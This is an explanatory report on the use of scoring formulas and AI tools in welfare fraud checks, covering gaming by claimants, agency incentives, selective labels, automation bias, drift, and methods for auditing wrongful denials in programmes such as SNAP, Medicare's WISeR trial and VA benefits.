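Six months later, about 300,000 households across the country answered questions about all four items in a separate government survey. Households in provinces where the benefits interview had included the television question were 15% less likely to report owning a television. Sales records showed no matching fall, and the researchers calculated that at least 96% of the drop came from changes in reporting, not ownership. A year later the difference had disappeared. The SIM card question had no detectable effect on reported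 or actual ownership.

This is good evidence that asking about an asset doesn't stop many people from buying it, but weaker evidence that people answer honestly when money is at stake. Some people seem to have hidden their televisions even from a survey unrelated to benefits. People may have hidden more in the benefits interview, where the experiment had no independent check on their answers. The effect was small in absolute terms because only about 11% of Indonesian households owned a flat-screen television.

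The harm to an honest family depends on how much weight the formula gives to the item that others hide. If it gives televisions a large weight, a family that admits to owning one could lose its place to a similar family that hid theirs. Misreporting in surveys can also affect later formulas, because governments fit them to survey data. If poor families hide their televisions from the survey, the new formula will treat owning one as stronger evidence of wealth than it really is.

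### When states have to meet an error target

An agency can game the measure that others use to judge it. In the United States, each state runs the food-aid scheme SNAP and rechecks a random sample of the households it pays. The payment error rate is overpayments plus underpayments, as a share of all benefits paid. It includes honest mistakes by staff and claimants, so it does not measure fraud.

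The federal government has traditionally paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. The 2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act requires states with error rates of 6% or more to pay part of it from fiscal year 2028. Their share is 5% for a rate between 6% and 8%, 10% for a rate between 8% and 10%, and 15% for anything higher. Moving into a higher bracket can cost a state tens of millions of dollars.

The rate does not count wrongful denials, according to a Brookings Institution analysis reported in States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Paying an eligible family $50 too little counts against a state, but refusing the family altogether does not. Federal rules require states to check a sample of refusals too, but those results go into a separate measure that does not affect what a state pays.

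Suppose a state pays $1 billion a year in benefits, including $85 million paid in error. Officials find that 10,000 households with complicated incomes receive $2,000 a year each and that 40% of them don't qualify. The table shows what would happen if the state refused all 10,000 households.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits paid | $1,000 million | $980 million |
| Payments in error | $85 million | $77 million |
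| Payment error rate | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| State's share of the cost | $100 million | $49 million |
| Eligible households refused | 0 | 6,000 |

The state would save $51 million by wrongly denying 6,000 households, and its official error rate would improve. It could not lawfully refuse a whole group like this, but it could ask them for more documents and close the cases of those who didn't send them. This would have a similar effect on eligible people who struggle with paperwork.

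States have manipulated this rate before, when much less money depended on it. In 2015 the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that states had used consultants and review committees to explain away errors in their samples instead of reporting them. The department did not publish a national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because the data were too unreliable. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had submitted false error data that helped them earn performance bonuses.

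Those states were accused of changing how they measured their mistakes, not of refusing eligible people to make their error rate look better. The new law strengthens the incentive to do either. Better measurement would make the error rate harder to manipulate, but it might also make states more tempted to refuse eligible people.

### AI checkers for food aid

Marketplace, an American business news programme, reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to find possible mistakes in SNAP applications before paying benefits.

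In an early example, Michigan's health department uses a tool built on Google's Vertex AI platform to read SNAP cases before payment and flag discrepancies. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could check only a small number of cases by hand. Michigan Public reports that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months. Knezek said it had caught more than $150,000 of potential payment errors in about 1,500 case reads, or around $100 per case read.

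Judging whether those flags helped claimants would require knowing how many were correct and how many concerned underpayments. A checker that catches underpayments gets eligible families more money, and one that catches overpayments early may spare them a later demand for repayment. A false flag could delay a payment or lead a reviewer who trusts it to refuse the claim. If the tool checks only cases that staff are about to pay, as Knezek's description suggests, it can't help eligible people whom staff have already refused.

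The department says its staff remain responsible for every decision. Knezek also told the senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although it mostly looks for ordinary error. A caseworker who thinks a flag means fraud may be less willing to accept an innocent explanation.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked for records showing that the tool works. It especially wants to know whether the tool makes more mistakes with complicated applications or those from people whose first language isn't English. If these applications contain more payment errors than average, a state trying to reduce its error rate also has the most to gain from refusing them.

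### Contractors paid from savings

A private contractor may have an even more direct interest in refusals. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a trial in six US states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. In the trial, technology companies use AI and other software to help review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery, before Medicare agrees to pay. CMS pays the companies a share of the money saved when they prevent treatment that Medicare should not cover.

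CMS argues that these treatments are prone to waste and fraud and can harm patients who don't need them. It says a licensed clinician, not software alone, must make every decision to refuse a request. It also adjusts the companies' pay based on the quality of their work and lets doctors resubmit a refused request as many times as they like.

These are real safeguards, but the clinicians work for companies that earn more when Medicare spends less. Suppose a company earns 10% of the savings from refusing a $10,000 treatment, as long as the refusal stands. A wrongful refusal that nobody challenges earns it $1,000. If doctors challenge one wrongful refusal in ten and always win, the company earns an average of $900 for each one. CMS would have to deduct $9,000 for every refusal overturned to remove the incentive:

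0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $9,000 = 0

If doctors challenged half the wrongful refusals, a $1,000 deduction would be enough. The percentages are invented, but they show why the quality adjustment can't rely only on complaints. CMS would need to examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody challenged.

A financial incentive is not evidence that a contractor has wrongly refused anyone. Paying a fixed fee per review would remove this incentive, although the contractor could then profit by rushing reviews. Some waste would also continue if the contractor had no reason to look for it.

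### What disclosure cost in Kenya

Secrecy can't remove incentives like these, because agencies and contractors know how they are paid. The argument for secrecy mainly concerns applicants, and the best test of it is a field experiment in Nairobi. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, gave about 1,500 smartphone owners an app that recorded their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts they made. It resembled apps that lenders use to decide who gets a small loan.

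In some weeks the app offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if it classified them, based on their phone use, as having a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Some people learned only what the characteristic was. Others, chosen at random, also saw the payment formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn if they used their phones differently. An example formula from Björkegren and colleagues pays 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent and another 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

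The researchers compared an ordinary formula, fitted to how people normally used their phones, with one designed to withstand gaming. To build the second, they first paid people to change one behaviour at a time and measured how much they changed it. In their model, a typical person changes a behaviour by:

β ÷ c

Here β is the payment for each extra call or text, and c measures how quickly the effort of changing the behaviour grows. For texts sent, c was 0.035. The ordinary income formula deducted 0.395 shillings per text, so the model predicts that people would send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035). The resistant formula deducted 0.107 shillings, which predicts about three fewer. Calls were harder to change, so the resistant formula kept most of the weight on calls.

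Gaming makes a formula less accurate mainly because some people are better at it than others. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid with accurate information about them, across all the characteristics tested.

| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
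|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Resistant formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula made its errors 23% larger. The resistant formula's errors, when it was disclosed, were only 9.3% larger than those of the secret ordinary formula, with a plausible range of about 1% to 18%. When both were secret, the resistant formula was no less accurate, so an agency worried about leaks could use it without publishing it.

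Simulations based on the same data suggest that retraining is a less reliable remedy. When designers repeatedly refitted the ordinary formula to people's changed behaviour, it came close to the resistant one after about four rounds and then got worse.

The experiment supports agencies' claim that secrecy reduces gaming. People who didn't know the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But participants had only a week to work it out, while benefit claimants may have years and can learn from advisers or one another. Disclosure could do more harm in a real benefit system because far more money is at stake, or less because payroll records are harder to change than the number of texts someone sends.

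The results also don't show how many people an agency would refuse as a result of disclosure, because payments in Kenya rose gradually with the score and nobody lost a benefit. The formulas were poor predictors even before anyone gamed them. In one version, phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in people's incomes.

### Which information needs to be secret?

In Britain, the dispute has centred on DWP's model for Universal Credit advances. DWP reported in 2024 that its fairness analysis of the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, but it did not publish the results. It said publishing them would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". Public Law Project, a legal charity, replied that without this information nobody could hold the department to account if it was using the technology unlawfully.

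An agency can separately disclose the inputs to its tool, the weight of each input, how often the tool is wrong and the reasons for a particular decision. Some of these disclosures help someone cheat much more than others, but both sides often talk about transparency as though an agency must reveal everything or nothing.

The strongest case for secrecy is for hiding the weights, since applicants can use them to work out which answers are worth changing and by how much. The Kenyan experiment disclosed the weights, so its 23% loss reflects unusually full disclosure. Colombia also shows that gaming can follow the release of a formula, but the government had given that formula to municipal officials, not the general public. Keeping it from applicants would not have stopped officials who had the pamphlet. A government that limits who sees the weights also needs to check for patterns like the jump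 at 47.

Inputs are harder to hide, because claimants can see the questions on a form. In Indonesia, public questions with a secret formula led to some misreporting but no detectable change in what people bought. An agency can protect itself better by checking important answers against other records than by treating the questions as secret. It has a better reason to hide an input that claimants don't supply, such as a pattern of linked bank accounts, if fraudsters who knew about it could easily avoid it.

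Error rates reveal very little that a fraudster could use. A fraudster can't easily use the finding that DWP's model is less often right about people aged 35 and over, since DWP already knows claimants' ages. But the finding does show the public that older claimants face more unnecessary checks. Very detailed figures, such as the error rate for every combination of answers, could reveal more to a fraudster. Overall rates and rates for large groups don't carry this risk, and the Kenyan results give no grounds for withholding them.

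The reasons for an individual decision matter most to someone who has lost a benefit. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents claimants, told States Newsroom that people accused by Michigan's unemployment system could reach a human only by appealing, and that the hearing meant little because nobody could explain the system's finding. Secrecy can also hide faults that affect many people. The coding errors in Arkansas's home-care algorithm became known only because disabled people sued.

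Giving a reason for a decision reveals something about how the agency checks claims. If HMRC tells a mother in Belfast that it has no record of her return flight, she learns that it uses airline data, and so would someone who had moved abroad. But a mother who still lives in Belfast can answer with payslips and a school letter, which the other person would have to forge. If many people shared their decision letters, they might work out part of the rule, so an agency may want to name the facts behind a decision without giving their weights. It could safely give more detail where it can verify the reply, because knowing what evidence would overturn a refusal is far more useful to someone who already has that evidence.

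## Why can an agency's own statistics miss wrongful denials?

Agencies seldom find out whether the people they refused were eligible, and they often treat a reviewer's refusal as proof that the tool was right. Their figures can therefore stay the same or improve while wrongful denials rise. Agencies miss more of these denials when they rely on overall accuracy rates or check only whether the software followed its rules.

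### Outcomes that nobody observes

In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer for a past case, such as whether a claim was proper. Labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases get one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether he would have come to court if released.

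Benefit agencies investigate claims that look suspicious, pay most of the rest without a full check, and rarely recheck claims they refused. An investigator could find out whether a refused claimant was eligible, whereas a lender can never observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but go unobserved, such as the claimant's eligibility, from outcomes that never happen, such as repayment of a loan that was refused.

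Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which arises when doctors are more likely to give the definitive test to patients whose first test was positive. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, judging the first test only on patients who got the definitive one makes its sensitivity look too high and false positives look too common. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

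The distortion can be large. Suppose the agency in the worked example fully investigates all 6,100 flagged claims but only 1% of the 93,900 unflagged ones. The 939 unflagged claims it investigates would include about 8 improper and 931 proper claims.

| | True rate | Rate among investigated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 99% (1,200 of 1,208) |
| False positive rate | 5% | 84% (4,900 of 5,831) |

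The agency can estimate the true rates by counting each of the 939 claims as 100, but only if staff picked those claims at random rather than on a hunch.

Appeals show whether some refusals were wrong, but the cases appealed are not typical. If an agency refuses 3,040 people, 100 appeal and 60 win, the number of wrongful denials could be anything from 60 to 3,000, even if the tribunal is always right. An agency that reports only 2% of its refusals as overturned is using the bottom of that range. A campaigner who applies the 60% success rate to everyone refused assumes that people who appeal are like those who don't. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives such ranges for other kinds of risk and shows how collecting more outcomes narrows them.

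People with strong evidence and a good adviser may be more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals would overstate how often denials are wrong. In Michigan, fraud findings survived only 8% of appeals, while later reviews suggest that about a third of all findings were sound. But people too ill to appeal or who never received the letter may be just as eligible as those who do appeal. Appeal figures also depend on how many people appeal, which may partly explain the rise in VA's count of errors in gathering evidence.

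### Refusals that count as proof

An agency often measures how accurate its flags are by looking at what reviewers decided. This is circular, because the flags influenced those decisions.

| | Reviewers uphold 10% of false flags | Reviewers uphold 40% of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that reviewers confirm | 1,570 | 3,040 |
| Share of flags that appear correct | 26% | 50% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 20% |
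| Wrongful denials | 490 | 1,960 |

The tool appears almost twice as accurate in the second column, although the software is the same and wrongful denials have quadrupled. Even the more careful reviewers make the tool look more accurate than it is, because they uphold 490 false flags and clear only 120 correct ones.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same problem in medicine, called incorporation bias, which occurs when a test's result helps determine the diagnosis that researchers use to check the test. In one example, researchers judged how well scans detected faulty brain shunts by whether doctors had decided to operate.

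*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured the effect in an experiment in which 410 people labelled data, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. The model scored much higher against labels people had chosen with its help than against labels from people working alone. The tasks were subjective, so some of the suggestions may have changed people's minds for good reasons. That explanation is weaker in a benefits office, where the questions are usually factual.

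An agency's statistics also depend on who reviews the tool's output. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's labels for tables of emissions data, and those who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of its mistakes. An agency could therefore raise a tool's recorded accuracy just by having staff who trust it check its work.

An agency that knows how often its reviewers are wrong can undo the distortion. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for people who check a model's answers, and it applies equally to flags:

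share confirmed = s × p + a × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share of flags that are correct, s is the share of correct flags that reviewers uphold, and a is the wrongful uphold rate. With the more deferential reviewers:

p = (0.498 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.20

The agency has to estimate s and a from something other than the reviewers' ordinary decisions, such as made-up test cases. Small errors in these values can greatly change the estimate of p. As calculated earlier, 400 test cases leave a margin of about five percentage points, so a might be 35% or 45%. The estimate of p would be 27% in the first case and 11% in the second.

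### What an accuracy rate leaves out

Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of wrongful denials even if the agency knew the correct decision for all 100,000 claims. In the worked example, the agency makes 490 wrongful denials and pays 920 improper claims, so 98.6% of its decisions are correct. If wrongful denials quadruple to 1,960, accuracy falls only to 97.1%. Paying every claim without review would be 98% accurate. The SNAP payment error rate leaves out refusals, so it is even less informative about them.

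An average can also hide a serious fault in one type of claim. Since 2020, VA has used software to decide many claims for the cost of a veteran's burial. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined 150 claims that the software completed between January 2023 and March 2024. The software correctly handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of allowances for the grave, close to VA's target of 93%. But VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) estimates that it mishandled 79% of claims for the cost of transporting the body.

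Out of about 12,500 claims, the software wrongly denied transport costs in roughly 4,000, and VA later corrected those denials. In about another 1,300, VA never paid the transport costs. The inspectors sampled only eligible people whose file held a funeral bill, so these rates don't apply to every burial claim.

This was drift caused by a change in the law. From January 2023, many more families could claim transport costs, but the software couldn't read an itemised bill and had no rule for passing these claims to staff. VA's quality team checked automated claims every month but didn't report the error until March 2023, after VA's lawyers pointed out the new law's full scope. Until then, the team had misunderstood the law in the same way as the people who wrote the software's rules. VA changed the software in August and finished rechecking about 5,600 claims the following February.

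An error rate also depends on what the agency counts as an error. About 900 claimants ticked a box saying they were not responsible for transport costs, but enclosed a bill showing they had incurred such costs. VA first told the inspectors that refusing these people was correct. It later clarified that staff may treat such a bill as a claim.

Breaking the figures down by group helps reveal wrongful denials only if the figures include refused people. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* calls it naive to compare groups only among accepted applicants. Two groups could have identical overpayment rates while the agency wrongly refuses far more people in one of them.

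### Did VA's software get 98% of survivors' claims wrong?

Another VA system pays monthly compensation to the families of veterans whose military service led to their death. It can grant a claim without human involvement. The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed 160 of the roughly 8,100 grants the system made between September 2023 and August 2024.

| Problem | Estimated number of decisions |
|---|---|
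| Any legal or procedural deficiency | At least 8,000 |
| Letter left out findings in the family's favour | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | About 6,500 |
| Wrong payment | At least 190 |

The headline of WFDD's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* is misleading. The evidence supported most of the grants, and many of the deficiencies were paperwork faults, such as listing only the death certificate as evidence. The inspectors' best estimate was that 418 decisions, or about 5%, involved a wrong payment. They emphasised the lower limit of 190 because they had found only nine such decisions in their sample.

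Some of the paperwork faults could still matter, because a widow who is never told of a finding in the family's favour may not know that she has already proved the point. Such a finding, for example that service caused the death, normally binds officials who look at the claim later.

The review can't show how often VA wrongly refuses survivors. The software sends staff any claim it can't grant, so every decision in the sample was an approval. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*, reported that the investigators found no inaccurate denials, but they had not examined any. The closest errors they found were underpayments, such as missing allowances for surviving spouses who needed a carer.

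VA's own checks had missed most of the deficiencies. Its checklist for claims that staff decide covers how they gathered evidence, whether they summarised it fully and whether the decision was appropriate. The checklist for automated claims mainly covers whether the software read the data correctly, followed its requirements and granted the right claims. It doesn't cover everything the law requires a letter to include.

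VA argues that it checks manual claims for variation between people, which software doesn't have. That is a fair reason for using different checklists, but software with a faulty rule repeats the fault every time. An analyst reported the incomplete lists of evidence in April 2020, and VA closed the report that month without acting on it. VA maintains that the automated decisions comply with the law, but it agreed to revise the checklist. Its earlier internal review of medical summaries, which reported 100% accuracy, had the same weakness.

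### How the three failures hide one another

Automation bias can hide drift. Suppose the invented tool's false positive rate rises from 5% to 8%, as in the earlier example, and the agency tracks the share of flags that reviewers confirm.

| | At launch | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Share confirmed if reviewers uphold 10% of false flags | 26% | 21% |
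| Share confirmed if reviewers uphold 40% of false flags | 50% | 47% |

The true share falls by a third, but with deferential reviewers the agency sees a drop of only three percentage points. Confirmed flags rise from 3,040 to 4,216, and managers could easily mistake the increase for a wave of fraud.

Gaming can look like harmless drift. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues list gaming as one reason new cases stop resembling the ones a model learned from. The table below covers two cases, one in which fraudsters learn to imitate honest claims and one in which they become less common.

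| | Fraudsters imitate honest claims | Improper claims fall by a third |
|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 2,000 | 1,333 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 60% |
| Correct flags | 800 | 800 |
| False flags | 4,900 | 4,933 |
| Improper claims missed | 1,200 | 533 |

An agency that investigates only flagged claims can't tell whether fraud has fallen or fraudsters have learned to imitate honest claimants, because the only large difference is in the claims it never examines. If fraud has fallen but the agency assumes gaming and lowers its threshold for flagging claims, it will flag more honest people while looking for imitators who don't exist.

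Retraining can then build the mistakes into the tool, as the earlier example of claimants with family abroad showed. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that selective labels can cause this even if every recorded outcome is true. In lending terms, their proof assumes that every applicant would repay, but the lender's model rejects nine in ten because of one trait. The lender sees repayments only from the other tenth, so retraining makes the model favour that tenth as strongly as its settings allow. If the lender had everyone's outcomes, the best version of the model would ignore the trait.

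The missing outcomes of rejected applicants are harder to handle when people also change their behaviour in response to the model. One proposed method sets a plausible range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then trains the model to do well even if the worst case in that range is true. In simulated lending, this did almost as well as if every outcome were known. The method works only if the range is right, and a benefits agency would also have to deal with recorded outcomes that are false because reviewers deferred to the tool.

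### What statistical correction can recover

Statisticians can correct for some missing outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows how to estimate a tool's average error in a new population before anyone uses it there. The method requires recorded facts about the new population, but it requires outcomes for only some of the old cases and none of the new ones. It doesn't depend on how the tool works, so an agency could use it to test a model whose workings the supplier keeps secret.

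Imagine an agency that uses a tool in the north and wants to extend it to the south, where more claimants are self-employed.

| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the north | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Investigated | 800 | 1,000 |
| Tool was wrong | 24 (3%) | 200 (20%) |
| Share of claims in the south | 50% | 50% |

The tool was wrong about 224 of the 1,800 investigated claims, or 12.4%. That overstates its error rate in the north, because the agency investigated self-employed people more often. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of northern claims gives 6.4% (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 20%). Using the southern shares gives 11.5%. An agency that corrected for its uneven investigations but not for the different mix of people in the south would expect an error rate of 6.4% there, little more than half the true rate.

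Real claims have too many combinations of facts for a table like this. Ulichney and Coston therefore use statistical models to estimate how likely each claim is to have a known outcome, how typical it is of the new population and how large the tool's error is likely to be. They combine these estimates so that an error in one has little effect on the result if the others are accurate.

They tested the method on American intensive-care records, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the right answer. It was less biased than the alternatives in the three hospitals whose patients differed from the original hospital's. They also applied it to real test results, but couldn't check those estimates because patients whose doctors had not ordered the test had no results to compare them with.

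The method depends on four assumptions, any of which could fail in a benefits office.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Among claims with the same recorded facts, those with known outcomes are typical | Officials investigate people who sounded evasive on the phone |
| The same facts imply the same chance of an improper claim in both populations | Honest tenants in the south move house more often |
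| Every kind of claim has some chance of investigation | The agency never examines unflagged claims |
| The old data include enough of every kind of claim found in the new population | The south has many seasonal workers and the north has almost none |

An agency can partly check whether it investigates every kind of claim. It can't tell from the same data whether officials acted on unrecorded impressions, or whether the facts mean the same thing in both places. In simulations, every method Ulichney and Coston tried became more biased as either problem grew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate when decision-makers see more than the records show.

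The correction can therefore account for a change in the mix of claimants, but not for a change in what their details indicate about their claims, which both drift and gaming can cause. It also relies on recorded outcomes being correct. If northern reviewers had wrongly upheld flags, their mistakes would carry over into the estimate for the south. An agency needs far fewer assumptions if it fully re-examines randomly chosen claims, including some it refused.

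## What testing and monitoring would catch each failure?

The most useful single check is a random audit of denials, in which independent staff fully re-examine a sample of refused claims. Automation bias, drift and a harsh response to gaming all lead an agency to refuse more eligible people, so the same audit can detect all three. But audits are slow, so an agency also needs quicker warning signs after launch, as well as tests before launch that can prevent some mistakes. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances has some of these protections, including a random control group and reviewers who don't see the score. Its main weakness is that DWP counts every refusal by a reviewer as correct.

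### Tests before launch

Developers usually test a model on past claims held out of its training data. If they choose those claims at random from the whole period, the test measures the model's average performance over that period. It is better to train the model on older claims and test it on the most recent ones with settled outcomes. Suppose a model flags 5% of proper claims from 2023 and 2024 but 8% of those from 2025. A random sample with equal numbers from each year would give a false positive rate of 6%, while a test on 2025 alone would give 8%, which is a better guide to 2026.

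Fixed rules need a different test. Lawyers can write fictional cases from the legislation and work out the right answers by hand, and developers can check whether the software produces the same results. A single case like that of the casual worker described earlier, who owed nothing but faced a bill of more than A$5,000, could have exposed Robodebt. The lawyers should work separately from the people who write the software's rules. VA's quality team missed the fault in the burial software because the team had misread the law in the same way as the rule-writers.

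The agency can then run the tool silently, so that it scores live claims while officials decide them as before without seeing the output. This reveals broken data feeds and shows how many flags staff would have to handle. HMRC changed its procedure between the pilot and the rollout of its travel match. A silent run of the new procedure, with payroll checks on a sample of matches, could have shown HMRC how many eligible parents were about to have their payments suspended.

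During the silent run, staff should fully investigate random samples of flagged and unflagged claims. In the worked example, a sample of 250 flagged claims would show that 80% of flags are false, to within five percentage points. Since nearly all claims are proper, that puts the false positive rate between about 4.7% and 5.3%. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because improper claims are rare among those the tool doesn't flag. A sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would contain only eight or nine improper ones, so sensitivity could be anywhere between about 47% and 82%.

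To measure automation bias, the agency needs a trial in which officials decide fictional claims with known answers, and a random half of the officials see the tool's flags. A silent run can't measure it, because officials never see the output. Suppose officials refuse 40% of eligible claimants when they see a false flag and 25% when they don't. In each group, the trial needs about 150 decisions on wrongly flagged claims from eligible people to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs more if a few officials make many decisions each, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

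To test for gaming, the agency should ask who supplies each input, how hard it would be to falsify and which other records could confirm it. An applicant can change a typed answer about household size in seconds, but needs an employer's help to change a payroll record. Staff can take a fictional improper claim and change one answer at a time until the flag disappears. If changing one unverifiable answer removes the flag, the formula relies too heavily on that answer. Staff can also add a small mistake that an honest applicant might make to a proper claim and see whether it is flagged. The exercise should include caseworkers, because officials in Colombia falsified answers or helped others do so.

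### When to stop using a tool

The agency should decide before launch what would make it stop using the software, because after launch managers will have savings targets to meet and spending to justify. A useful stopping rule specifies a measurement, a limit, a person with the power to act and a remedy for people already refused. For example, the agency might suspend all flags if audits show with 95% confidence that more than 45% of denials are wrongful, and restore payments until staff have rechecked the denials. If the software fails a legal test case, the agency should switch off the faulty rule immediately, because that rule affects everyone in the same position.

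A tool that selects claims for review should also have to find mistakes more often than random sampling does. In a 2023 hearing described in Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*, a British MP pointed out that DWP's targeted reviews were finding mistakes in about 30% of claims, the same share as random sampling. He asked why the department was spending money on targeting. An official replied that AI could achieve a higher rate. IBTimes UK reports that DWP would consider alternatives if the model it is now testing for these reviews doesn't perform as expected. That commitment is sensible, but it would be easier to enforce if DWP published the rate it expects.

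### Warning signs after launch

| Failure | Signal | Method | Delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Officials uphold more false flags | Test cases with known errors | Weeks | Officials may recognise the tests |
| Automation bias | Officials override few wrong flags | Override rates split by whether the tool was right | Months | Someone must establish the right answer |
| Drift | Inputs change | Comparison with inputs at launch | Days | A change in what the inputs mean |
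| Drift | Mistakes increase | Repeated tests on audited outcomes | Months | Small or recent increases |
| Drift | A legal test case fails | Rerunning the cases after every rule or software change | Hours | Changes that nobody told the agency about |
| Gaming | Scores bunch at a cut-off, or answers shift suddenly | Comparison with nearby scores and outside records | Weeks | Careful gaming |
| Gaming | Answers turn out to be false | Full checks on a random sample | Months | Rare kinds of gaming |

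An overall override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers in one office override 60% of false flags and 10% of correct ones. With the 6,100 flags in the worked example, they override about half of all flags, as would reviewers in a second office who decide by tossing a coin. The first office wrongly denies 1,960 people and lets through 120 improper claims, while the second wrongly denies 2,450 people and lets through 600 improper claims. To tell the offices apart, the agency has to re-examine some of the flags reviewers upheld and some they cleared.

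When a score decides who qualifies, bunching just on the qualifying side of the cut-off is a good sign of gaming. If 1,000 households score within one point of the cut-off and scores are spread smoothly, about 500 should fall on each side, and chance would rarely shift that number by more than 31. If 560 fall on the qualifying side, someone has probably changed answers, and a breakdown by office or interviewer may show where. But even if all 60 extra households crossed the line dishonestly, an agency that treats all 560 as suspects will wrongly flag the other 500. Some of the 60 may also have qualified through a real change in circumstances.

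A sudden change in what people report is more suspicious if independent records don't show a matching change, as when Indonesian households reported owning fewer televisions while sales held steady. The agency should first rule out a redesigned form, which can produce the same pattern.

Neither signal would catch fraudsters who copy the details of ordinary claims. To detect them, staff have to verify randomly chosen claims that the tool did not flag. If imitation cuts the tool's sensitivity in the worked example from 60% to 40%, the share of unflagged claims that are improper rises only from 0.85% to 1.27%, and detecting that rise takes about 4,300 checks.

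### Why input alarms miss some drift

Agencies can monitor inputs cheaply because they don't need to know whether any claim was proper. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of claims in each category at launch with the share now:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the self-employed share of claims rises from one in six to one in three. Then:

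(0.333 − 0.167) × ln(0.333 ÷ 0.167) + (0.667 − 0.833) × ln(0.667 ÷ 0.833) = 0.15

A rule of thumb in credit scoring is that an index below 0.1 means the population is stable and one above 0.25 means a major change. This shift falls between the two, yet in an earlier example the same change in the mix of claimants raised the false positive rate from 5% to 8%. The index can also give a false alarm. If the share of people applying by phone rises from 20% to 50%, the index is 0.42, even if the tool handles phone and paper applications equally well.

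A more serious problem is that the index uses only x, the facts about each claim, so it can't detect a change in P(y|x), the chance that a claim with those facts is improper. Suppose that last year and this year, 3,000 of 100,000 parents had a recorded flight out of the country and no recorded flight back. Last year half of those 3,000 had emigrated, but this year only a fifth had, because more families came home by ferry or over a land border. The share with a missing flight didn't change, so the index is zero, even though false flags rose from 1,500 to 2,400. To detect the change, someone has to find out where the parents live.

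### How many denials to audit

In a random audit, staff who had no part in the original decision collect the evidence again, including from the claimant, and decide whether the denial was right. They shouldn't see the flag or the first reviewer's reasons. The sample should include claimants the agency denied because they never replied.

At launch, the worked example has 1,080 justified denials and 490 wrongful ones, so 31% of denials are wrongful. If drift raises the false positive rate to 8%, wrongful denials rise to 784 and their share to 42%. The number of audits needed to detect this rise is:

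n = (1.96 × √(0.312 × 0.688) + 0.84 × √(0.421 × 0.579))² ÷ (0.421 − 0.312)² ≈ 147

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 to 80% power. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance at each rate. The agency therefore needs about 150 audits. At four hours each, that is 600 hours, less than half of one full-time job for a year. The audits would also find around 60 people who should get their money back.

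This calculation assumes that the agency already knows the 31% starting rate precisely. If it has to estimate that rate from audits at launch, it needs about 310 then and another 310 later. Smaller changes take many more audits to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Even with a known starting rate, a rise to 37% would take about 510 audits to detect.

Faster auditing also limits the harm from drift. If the agency handles the 100,000 claims over a year and audits 15 denials a month, it takes ten months to reach 150 audits. By then, drift has caused about 245 extra wrongful denials. At 50 audits a month, it takes three months, and drift has caused about 74.

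An agency that runs an ordinary test every month will eventually get a false alarm. With a 5% risk each time, the chance of at least one in two years is 71%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, offer a sequential test, which an agency can check as often as it likes without exceeding its chosen risk of ever raising a false alarm. It compares a cautious estimate of the current error rate with a generous estimate of the rate at launch, and gives a warning if:

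lower limit now > upper limit at launch + tolerance

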